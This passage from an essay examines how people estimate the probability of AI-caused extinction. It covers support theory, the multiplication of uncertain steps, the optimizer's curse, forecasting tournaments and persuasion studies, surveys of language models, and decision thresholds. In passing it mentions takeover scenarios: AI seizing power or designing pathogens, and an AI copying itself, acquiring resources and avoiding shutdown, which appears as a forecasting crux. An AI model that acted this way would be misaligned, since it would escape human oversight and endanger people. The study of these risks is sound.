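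Tversky and Koehler explained such results with *support theory*. People judge a description of an event by how much evidence for it comes to mind, which the theory calls its support. If *s*(*A*) is the support for one description and *s*(*B*) is the support for the alternative, the judged probability of *A* is

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Breaking a description into parts usually adds support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them seem more important. Suppose someone's support is 1 for "AI causes extinction" and 9 for "it does not", so she says 10%. An interviewer then asks how likely AI is to cause extinction through an engineered virus, a war between armies run by AI or a gradual loss of control. If each has a support of 0.6, the total is 1.8, and her answer rises to 1.8/10.8, or about 17%, even though she has learned nothing about AI.

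The higher figure can be more accurate. Natural causes actually accounted for about 92% of deaths, so the students' estimate of 73% was closer to the truth than their 58%. But the same students overestimated unnatural deaths, and did so by more when they judged accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately. Splitting an outcome raised the estimates whether they were already too high or too low.

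An interviewer can reduce the effect by listing specific possibilities on both sides. If she asks about three ways AI could kill everyone, she should also ask about several reasons it might not, such as slow progress, successful safety research or strict international limits. No number of items for each side is neutral, so this only makes the question less lopsided.

### Multiplying steps when each one is uncertain

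Even people who agree on the steps may disagree greatly about how likely each is. In 2022 a health economist argued that multiplying the average answers hides the effect of this disagreement. Suppose there are two steps, and an observer can't tell whether the chance of each is 10% or 90%. The four possible combinations are equally likely and give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Multiplying the average chances gives 25%, but in three of the four cases the risk is below 10%.

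The economist applied this to a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed advanced AI would be invented. He surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an AI nobody could control would cause a catastrophe. The respondents gave roughly the same figure when he asked them directly for the overall chance, so in this group the steps had not lowered the total much. This is only weak evidence that the steps were well chosen, because people may adjust one answer to fit another.

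He then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and roughly one in twenty was 50% or more. He suggested that humanity more likely than not lives in a low-risk world, and that funders should try to find out whether it does. The most informative question seemed to be whether people could contain a powerful AI that was trying to take over.

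His headline figure of 1.6% is much harder to defend. It is a *geometric mean of odds*, found by multiplying the odds from all *n* results and taking the *n*th root. Very low results pull this average down strongly. In the two-step example it gives 12.5%, although a ticket that pays $100 if the disaster happens would be worth $25 on average. Anyone deciding how to act on the whole set of results needs the ordinary average, which was 9.65% in his simulation. The overall probability cannot be 1.6%, because his results gave a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%, and this alone contributes at least 2.7% to the total.

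Critics also objected to mixing one person's answers with another's. If an optimist gives 20% to each of six steps and a pessimist gives 95%, the optimist's overall probability is 0.006% and the pessimist's is 74%. Someone who trusts them equally should average these and say 37%. If she instead picks each step's figure at random from one of the two, the average falls to 3.6%, because most combinations include several of the optimist's low figures. Mixing makes sense only if a person's error on one step is unrelated to their errors on the others. But the two probably disagree because they see the world differently, so one of them is likely to be closer to the truth on every step.

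In reply to such criticism, the economist recalculated the averages with each respondent's answers kept together. The ordinary average rose from 9.65% to about 17%, and the geometric average from 1.6% to 2.3%. When he instead removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric average rose to about 7%. The general point still holds, since uncertain steps do produce many low-risk cases and a few very dangerous ones, but it is no reason for the researcher to replace her 10% with 1.6%.

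### Whether the top-ranked risk is overestimated

An estimate can also be too high because of how people came to ask about that risk. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency for the top item in a ranking to be there partly because it was overestimated. Suppose one threat has a true probability of 0.25% and another has 1%. If an analyst puts the first at 2%, eight times too high, and the second at 1.1%, the less likely threat ranks first. The same problem affects auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

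titotal, a blogger, built a simulation to see how large the effect might be for existential risks. An imaginary analyst examines 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a *power law* with a minimum of one in ten million, under which a risk ten times as high is also ten times as rare. The analyst's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate of the top-ranked threat was more than 50,000-fold.

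The typical overestimate varied greatly with the settings. It was about a thousandfold with 10 threats and about a millionfold with 1,000. It shrank roughly a hundredfold if the analyst's errors were typically within a factor of 10. Even an analyst who on average underestimated every threat a thousandfold still overestimated the top one about tenfold. With enough favourable settings together, the overestimate disappeared.

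The ranking is also biased towards threats that are hard to judge. In another simulation, titotal compared 50 well-studied threats with 50 speculative ones whose true risks followed the same pattern but whose estimates had larger errors. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, when the well-studied one was typically four times as dangerous as the speculative one. This bias could affect comparisons between AI and nuclear war, because there is less evidence about AI.

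A reader objected that the settings produced the conclusion. In a typical run, the true risks differed by a factor of about 100, while the errors ranged much more widely, so the ranking mostly reflected the errors. In response, titotal presented a run in which the most dangerous threat was about ten million times as likely to cause extinction as the least dangerous. With those settings, the median overestimate was still more than a hundredfold.

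The power law may matter even more than the size of the errors. Under the original settings, a given threat has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true probability above 1%, so the chance that any of the 100 does is about 1 in 1,000. These settings make it almost certain that no threat in the simulation is as dangerous as many people think AI is. With the flatter power law from titotal's reply and the same minimum, the chance that at least one threat exceeds 1% is about 27%. titotal admits that the power law is the most likely weak point. It comes from measurements such as the sizes of earthquakes and the deaths in terrorist attacks, and nobody has a list of true extinction risks to compare it with.

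The researcher could object that she has only judged AI and never ranked a hundred threats. titotal replies that people ask her about AI rather than supervolcanoes because earlier writers had already ranked it near the top. If she shares those writers' assumptions, she may share their errors. This is a reason for her to check where her assumptions came from, but a weaker reason to cut her estimate, since the earlier writers may have ranked AI highly because the danger is real.

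If she does want to correct for the curse, she has to decide how dangerous threats of this kind usually are and how large her own errors tend to be. Measure risks in powers of ten, so that 10% is −1 and one in a million is −6. Let *m* be the typical risk of such a threat, *s* the usual spread of threats around it, *e* the usual size of her error and *x* her estimate. If the risks and the errors both follow bell curves on this scale, her corrected estimate is

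*m* + (*x* − *m*) × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

The result moves closer to the typical risk as her errors grow relative to the real differences between threats. The table shows how this changes her 10%.

| Typical risk of such threats | Usual spread between threats | Usual size of her error | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Tenfold | Hundredfold | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | Tenfold | About threefold | 1% |
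| 1 in 100 | Tenfold | Hundredfold | 1.6% |

An estimate corrected with the right figures does not need to be lowered further because it ranked highest. But the researcher has no record that shows the typical risk. If she guesses it by intuition, changing her guess from one in a million to one in a hundred raises her answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1.6%, even though the arguments about AI are the same.

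## What forecasters and AI researchers did when their estimates clashed

A researcher cannot work out alone how dangerous threats like AI usually are, but she can argue about it with people who start from different estimates. If stated probabilities rest on evidence, people who exchange reasons for long enough should move closer to agreement. If the probabilities mostly reflect what people already felt, months of argument may barely change them. Since 2022, forecasters and AI researchers have held several such arguments and had their estimates recorded.

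### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT. It had 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Most of the experts specialized in a particular danger, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Participants worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and explaining their reasons. The institute offered prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030.

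After four months of discussion, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed clues about the distant future as ideal reasoners would, but less so if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

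They point out that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. The first pattern has an innocent explanation, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it far exceeds human ability has no reason to forecast disaster next year. The second is harder to excuse, because the institute was rewarding participants for accurately predicting one another's forecasts.

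The tournament was a weaker test of argument than its length suggests. One superforecaster wrote afterwards that the discussion had reached sharply diminishing returns within a couple of weeks, and that the organisers had spread it over too many of the 59 questions. One person thought it a mystery how a machine could understand causes, and the superforecaster changed his mind by pointing him to Judea Pearl's work on causality. But the superforecaster suspected that this person had other doubts, which they never discussed. Another participant saw people incoherently give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

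About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, members of a charitable movement in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' higher estimate may therefore partly reflect who becomes an expert on such risks. The background material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which may have made some participants reluctant to give a very different figure.

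### The reasons they wrote down

Each team summarised its members' arguments. Many reasons for a low forecast were general expectations that the world would carry on much as before. Members argued that people had wrongly predicted human-level AI many times, that governments would regulate a dangerous technology, and that armies would fight a machine that tried to seize factories and mines. They also argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 live in uncontacted tribes, twice the number of survivors needed for humanity not to count as extinct. Another said a hostile AI would have as little reason to exterminate such people as to exterminate raccoons.

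People arguing for a high forecast more often reasoned step by step. In their account, computing power keeps growing, so AI as capable as people arrives within decades. Companies and armies give it control of important systems because it is efficient. Its goals differ from those of its makers, who get only a few chances to correct it if it improves quickly. It then has several ways to kill people, such as designing a pathogen.

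The two kinds of reason overlap somewhat. Growth in computing power is itself a past trend that people expect to continue, and some forecasters with low estimates objected to a particular step, such as the claim that current methods can produce human-level AI. But the two kinds often address different questions. For example, AI could take power without hunting down the last few thousand people, so the argument that remote tribes would survive doesn't rebut the argument that AI will take power, or vice versa.

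Part of the gap comes from the tournament's definition of extinction. If AI ruled the world and a million people survived, that would not count as extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, over five times the group's figure for extinction.

Another part of the disagreement may be about timing. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. The table gives the respondents' medians alongside their original estimates.

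| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if such AI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if such AI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters' in the first row and just over twice theirs in the last. The two groups seem to disagree more about when AI becomes dangerous than about whether it does. However, the later questions asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it, and the superforecasters in the tournament had already given a median of 1% to extinction from all causes by 2100. Some of the apparent rise may therefore come from counting other disasters, and only 23 experts answered.

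### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

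| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

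These four results favour the experts' expectations over the superforecasters' on the subject where the two groups disagreed most. The results are far from independent, because a general surge in AI would raise all four, so multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, overstates the evidence. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, it still favours the experts by something like 2 or 4 to 1.

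The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology. They were more accurate only on AI, so the results don't show that experts are generally better forecasters.

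Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The rules did well on average, but that doesn't show that things will carry on as before. Such rules score well until something unprecedented happens, and the dispute is about unprecedented events.

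The institute also checked whether the most accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy on these 38 questions is almost no help in deciding whose estimates of extinction risk to believe.

The surprise about AI should still raise a superforecaster's estimate somewhat. Suppose her 0.38% came from a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives this century and a 0.76% chance of extinction if it does. If the surprise made her certain that it will arrive, her estimate would double to 0.76%, still only about a quarter of the experts' 3%. Faster progress might also leave less time to make AI safe, which would raise the chance of extinction if advanced AI arrives, but an exam score does not show by how much.

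### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. This was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants read, forecast and argued online and by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31.

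The forecasters and AI researchers were judging the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap narrowed from 250-fold to about 170-fold, and many participants did not credit the other side's arguments for their change.

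Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had simply misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the concerned group began its own summary by saying that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics left this point out when they summarised the group's case. The omission matters because an estimate depends heavily on which list of steps a person starts from.

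In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says there is no evidence that people would have agreed after spending 1,000 hours on the subject. Nobody has tried this, so there is also no evidence that they would have kept disagreeing.

### Looking for an event that would change minds

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's estimates as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. Without that finding, a coherent sceptic's estimate would fall only slightly, to about 0.09%, so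 she would expect to learn very little from the question.

For the median pair of participants, one of the top cruxes was expected to close about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap. Several popular debate topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were expected to close even less. The two sides would also be swayed by different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to involve research on controlling AI, while the sceptics' tended to involve lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly sought power.

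The sceptics and the concerned group agreed on more than you would expect from their headline estimates. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including very large falls in population or well-being. Both expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics around 2450 and the concerned group around 2045. Many of the sceptics also found their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high.

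The thousand-year figures are weak evidence that the dispute is only about timing. Nobody has practice forecasting a thousand years ahead, and the range of bad outcomes is so wide that people could say yes for many different reasons.

### Whether a stubborn gap proves that feeling is in charge

Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree widely. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) and a concerned participant puts it at 25% (odds of 1 to 3). They then see something that both consider ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by ten, which raises the sceptic's estimate to about 1% and the concerned participant's to about 77%.

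In percentage points they are now much further apart, yet neither has made a mistake. Their odds still differ by a factor of 333, as they did before the evidence, and will continue to as long as they agree about how strong each piece of evidence is. Their probabilities can become practically indistinguishable if enough evidence points the same way, but eight weeks gave it no time to accumulate. So a failure to converge shows that the starting points matter a great deal, not that either group was rationalising a feeling. Those starting points could come from evidence, temperament or the company people keep.

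The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. People can state and defend either choice of reference class, but they may choose it because it fits how safe the world already feels to them.

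Two findings suggest that the disagreement is about more than AI. In the tournament, people's beliefs about different risks were correlated, and Karger suggests in the interview that some people may think of the world as fragile and others as resilient. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers is reasonable if they have good judgement, but a group can then keep its view because each member is waiting for the others to change theirs.

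The concerned participants were also more willing to trust arguments with several steps. One reader asked whether they trust such arguments in general or only about AI, where they are attached to the conclusion. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain it step by step, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to test whether this difference also appears in other debates.

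The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how most experts would behave. Many of the concerned participants were recruited through the effective altruism movement or through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. People picked for holding firm views may be harder to persuade than their colleagues.

### A panel that asks again

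In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes its current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is planned to survey the same people over three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that experts' uncertainty about their own answers and their disagreement with one another each accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts.

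Suppose experts are forecasting the year of some breakthrough. The total variance is the average variance within each expert's forecast plus the variance between the experts' best guesses. If the two parts are equal, and the best guesses typically fall ten years from the average, then a typical expert is also unsure of her own guess by about ten years. So people who seem to disagree firmly may each doubt their own number nearly as much as they doubt a colleague's. The panel's result covers all its questions together, though, and may not hold for extinction.

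In 2026 the panel began to revisit earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the eighth round, members answered for a second time a question from the summer of 2025 about how AI will affect society by 2040. In the ninth round, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and directly from AI.

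Asking the same people a question again shows who changed their estimates, unlike comparing two separate surveys, but it doesn't show why. Although panel members write down their reasons, 1.7 million words of them in the report by Murphy and colleagues, a person can change her estimate because of a frightening week and then find an argument for it.

Readers also found an error in how the institute treated a panel question that involved predicting other people's judgements, and the institute revised its report. Such predictions are easy to confuse with the respondent's own view. Someone who expects 30% of her colleagues to call AI progress rapid may herself be almost certain that it won't be rapid.

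### An hour at Harvard

People who have not yet formed a view may be much easier to sway. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, for about 35 minutes before taking questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event.

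Participants chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies go largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average rose by only about 6 points, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
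|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers started with much the same estimates as everyone else, so their starting point does not explain why they moved more. They may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, in which case they were right to move. Or they may have moved because the only replies they had heard to those arguments were the ones Kestin raised. The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two people.

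Confidence also rose, most of all among people with little prior familiarity with the subject. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker can raise both without being right, so the link is weak evidence that people had updated well.

Soares helped write the study of his own talk, and he and Kestin list most of its other weaknesses. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody polled the audience again a month later, when their memory of the evening would have faded.

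### Reading that changed almost nothing

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and gave each of them one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings about technology, including a vivid account of the near future. The fourth, used for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Respondents' views on statements about the danger shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to establish that the readings had any effect, and the warnings did not clearly shift views more than the article did.

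Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people could switch off if it misbehaved. Others saw it as an agent that would come to protect itself and seek control. When the two groups read the same warning, they may therefore be judging different kinds of system.

Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Of the respondents who knew about *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. The correlations are also weak. Familiarity with one central idea, that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, accounted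 for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated. And the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration typically spent 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their minds, so unfamiliarity cannot explain their view.

Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded to the survey, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme he had joined himself. He asked people to rate their agreement on a five-point scale rather than give probabilities, so someone whose estimate rose from 1% to 3% after the reading might well have ticked the same box.

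The Harvard audience and Field's experts differed in too many ways to say why only one group changed its views. Hearing a speaker in person for an hour is a much stronger experience than reading a text for five minutes, and it appeals to feeling as well as reason. The results still fit the pattern in the tournament, where people who had already thought about the subject kept their estimates.

### Asking language models

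For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 language models in November 2026 the question that AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023, about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers' median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

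Many of these models can work through a problem in text before they answer, and users can often choose how much. Kauk tried every setting and found that more reasoning barely changed the estimate. The odds were about 7% higher at the maximum setting than at the medium one, which would raise an estimate of 10% to 10.6%, and even that difference could easily have been chance. However, the interval that each model gave around its estimate became wider with maximum reasoning, indicating more uncertainty. Most of the widening was toward higher risk, with the upper end rising by 2.7 percentage points. The Harvard audience, by contrast, had become more confident after an hour of argument.

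The 241 models do not provide 241 independent pieces of evidence for the researcher's 10%, because they learned from text that people wrote, much of it the same text, and companies then trained them further in how to answer. Their agreement can therefore reflect shared sources. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk says that the answers are not independent judgements and that a model's output is not a belief. He also warns that the models may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

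We can infer little from the steadiness of the estimate, for the same reason. These models had no internet access, so reasoning for longer gave them no new evidence about AI. A model's answer would stay near 10% whether that figure followed from everything it had learned or it had picked up the figure from published estimates and was finding reasons to support it. The researcher's own 10% could look just as steady to others in either case.

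More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. They may draw better conclusions from what people have written, or may have absorbed more of the writing by people who are worried. Newer models gave estimates that were closer together but not higher. The closer agreement could be a sign of better judgement or of more shared training data.

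The wording may have mattered too. Kauk used a single prompt in English. It repeated the survey question word for word, but it also described four ways AI could cause a catastrophe, for a later part of the answer. A model receives the whole prompt before it starts answering, and people, at least, tend to give higher probabilities when a question lists specific causes. Kauk proposes varying the wording and the language, and testing whether the answer changes when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. A model trained that way could not simply repeat a survey, though its training data would still include people's arguments and fears about AI.

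## Ways of combining the two, and of deciding when they still disagree

The researcher may never learn whether her 10% follows from the evidence or whether she picked it up from other people, but she still has to decide what to do with it and with her calm. Some people let one answer overrule the other. Yudkowsky advises doing the math, then burning it and going with the feeling. Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate once he noticed how frightened he expected to become. Mowshowitz keeps both answers, stating a roughly 70% chance of catastrophe while planning for retirement. Hinton also considers what other people think.

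### Hinton's two figures

Hinton is known for putting the risk at 10% to 20%, but in a 2024 video he said he actually thought the existential threat was "more than 50%" and didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He thought 10% to 20% was plausible after taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

The higher figure is his *independent impression*, what he would believe from his own reasoning alone. The lower one appears to be his *all-things-considered view*, which also gives weight to other people's judgements. The all-things-considered view is usually the better guide to action, because colleagues may have noticed something he missed, but the independent impression is more useful to anyone who wants to pool opinions.

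Suppose Ann puts a risk at 50%, and Ben and Cara would each put it at 5%. The average is 20%. But Ben talks to Ann first, moves halfway towards her and tells Cara 27.5%. Cara assumes this is Ben's own impression, averages it with Ann's 50% and her own 5%, and also arrives at 27.5%. Ann's opinion now makes up half of Cara's answer instead of a third.

Aird (2020), who compiled a database of published estimates of existential risk, warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's. One exception he records is the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who gave about 5% for one kind of AI catastrophe and said this was his opinion before allowing for other people's views.

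Hinton's adjustment is large. If his own figure is 50%, his final figure is 15%, and the people he knows average 5%, he gives his own view a weight of only 22%. That could be sensible for someone with many well-informed colleagues, but less so if those colleagues had already adjusted their figures towards one another, as Ben did.

He may also have kept believing the higher figure and chosen the lower one because it was easier to defend in public. His remark that he doesn't say 50% fits that reading too. If so, his 10% to 20% would be closer to one of Karnofsky's modesty probabilities than to a belief, and he would use the higher figure for a decision that affected only himself.

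The researcher can't assume that her calm is an independent impression either. She may have picked it up from colleagues who discuss extinction as a routine part of their day. Writing down her estimate before asking anyone else would help, although what they have already told her may have influenced it.

### Averaging an argument and a feeling

A person can average the probabilities from her argument and her feeling, as she might average two colleagues' estimates. Suppose her argument leads her to 50%, but backward mapping puts her felt risk at 2%. The ordinary mean is 26%. The health economist used the geometric mean of odds for his simulated results, which here gives 12.5%. Probabilities of 50% and 2% are odds of 1 and 1/49, and the square root of their product is 1/7, which is a probability of 12.5%.

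The ordinary mean suits someone who thinks one of the two answers is right but can't tell which. It is the collider formula with a 50% chance that the argument is sound and a 2% risk if it isn't.

The geometric mean suits someone who regards both answers as imperfect estimates of the same quantity, each as likely to be too high as too low. Here it gives odds of 1/7. If that is right, the odds she feels are too low by a factor of seven, and the odds from the argument are too high by the same factor.

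Which average she chooses matters more as her felt risk gets lower. If it were 0.02% instead of 2%, the ordinary mean would fall only from 26% to 25%, and it can't go below 25% however safe she feels. The geometric mean would drop from 12.5% to 1.4%, even though few people can feel any difference between two risks that small.

Both calculations also weighted the argument and the feeling equally, which was an assumption. Changing the weights changes the answer at least as much as changing the type of average does.

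| Weight on the argument | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 4% |
| 50% | 26% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 40% | 31% |

She has to find the weight somewhere else, for example in how often arguments of this kind have misled her. In the ordinary mean, the weight on the argument is the chance that it is sound, as long as she would believe 2% if the argument were unsound.

That condition is easy to break. If she already knew the argument when her gut feeling settled on 2%, the feeling may partly reflect the argument, in which case averaging counts it twice. If the feeling dates from before she read the argument, she is averaging her conclusion with a reaction she had before seeing the evidence.

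### One chain of reasoning or many perspectives

An ordinary average of probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how far any one argument can raise it. Estimates of how much good an action would do have no such limit, so one argument with an extreme conclusion can outweigh all the others. Karnofsky's *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking* (2014) addresses this problem. In *sequence thinking*, a person breaks a question into steps, makes her best guess at each one and accepts whatever follows. In *cluster thinking*, she considers the decision from several perspectives, works out what she should do according to each, and weighs the results, giving less weight to perspectives she is unsure about.

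Suppose a donor is choosing between malaria nets and a project to make AI safer. A long argument implies that the project does 10,000 times as much good per dollar. She gives the argument a 1% chance of being right and thinks the project is useless otherwise. The project's expected good per dollar is still 100 times that of the nets. At the same 1%, an argument that implied a millionfold advantage would make it 10,000 times that of the nets, so a big enough claim can always outweigh her doubts about the argument.

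A cluster thinker would also ask which group has a record of success, what informed outsiders recommend and how similar arguments have turned out. If the argument gets a tenth of the total weight, it can't override the other perspectives by itself, whether it implies a 10,000-fold advantage or a millionfold one.

The limit applies to correct arguments too. If the project really is 10,000 times as good, the cluster thinker may give her money to the nets and never discover what she passed up. Weights are also hard for other people to inspect, so prejudice can affect them unnoticed. Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for reaching decisions but thinks sequence thinking is better for developing and discussing ideas, since other people can see which step they reject.

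The researcher could consider the argument for doom alongside the AI researchers' median of 5%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and her own calm. But if her calm came from reading the superforecasters, treating these as four separate perspectives would count the superforecasters' view twice. Even if all four are separate, she may not need to merge them into one probability, because they may all support the same choice.

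### When both answers lead to the same choice

Hinton told the Guardian in October 2026 that nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Suppose a taxi costs $40 more than the bus, and a passenger considers being in a crash as bad as losing $1 million. The taxi is worth the extra money if the chance of a crash is above 1 in 25,000 ($40 divided by $1 million). Someone who thinks the chance is 2% and someone who thinks it is 50% should both take the taxi, so they don't need to agree on the probability to make the decision.

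The taxi removes the danger completely. A policy on AI would at best remove part of it. Let *C* be the cost of a policy, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens and *f* the fraction of the risk that the policy removes. The policy is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above

*p** = *C* / (*f* × *L*).

As a rough example, suppose each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, so *L* is $8,000 trillion, and each policy would remove a tenth of the risk. The table compares four policies for a person whose argument leads to a risk of 50% but whose felt risk is 2%.

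| Cost of the policy | Break-even probability | Choice at 2% | Choice at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | 0.01% | Adopt | Adopt |
| $8 trillion | 1% | Adopt | Adopt |
| $160 trillion | 20% | Reject | Adopt |
| $480 trillion | 60% | Reject | Reject |

She has to resolve the conflict only for the $160 trillion policy, which would cost more than the whole world produces in a year. Even then, she only needs to know whether the probability is above 20%. If she uses the ordinary mean, it is above 20% when she gives the argument a weight of more than 37.5%. She can ask whether the argument has a better than 37.5% chance of being sound, which may be easier to think about than the chance of extinction. If she insists on equal weights, her decision depends on which average she uses, because one gives 26% and the other gives 12.5%.

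The break-even points are only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate them, including *f*, the share of the risk a policy would remove. If the policies would remove a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, every break-even probability would be a hundred times higher. The $80 billion policy would still be worth its cost at both 2% and 50%, but the $8 trillion one would not be at either. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI may increase the risk, which would make *f* negative, and the policies would then not be worth their cost at any probability of extinction. People who agree on the probability can easily disagree about *f*, which nobody has tested either.

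A threshold also can't rank the policies that pass it. At these prices a government could justify far more $80 billion programmes than it could afford.

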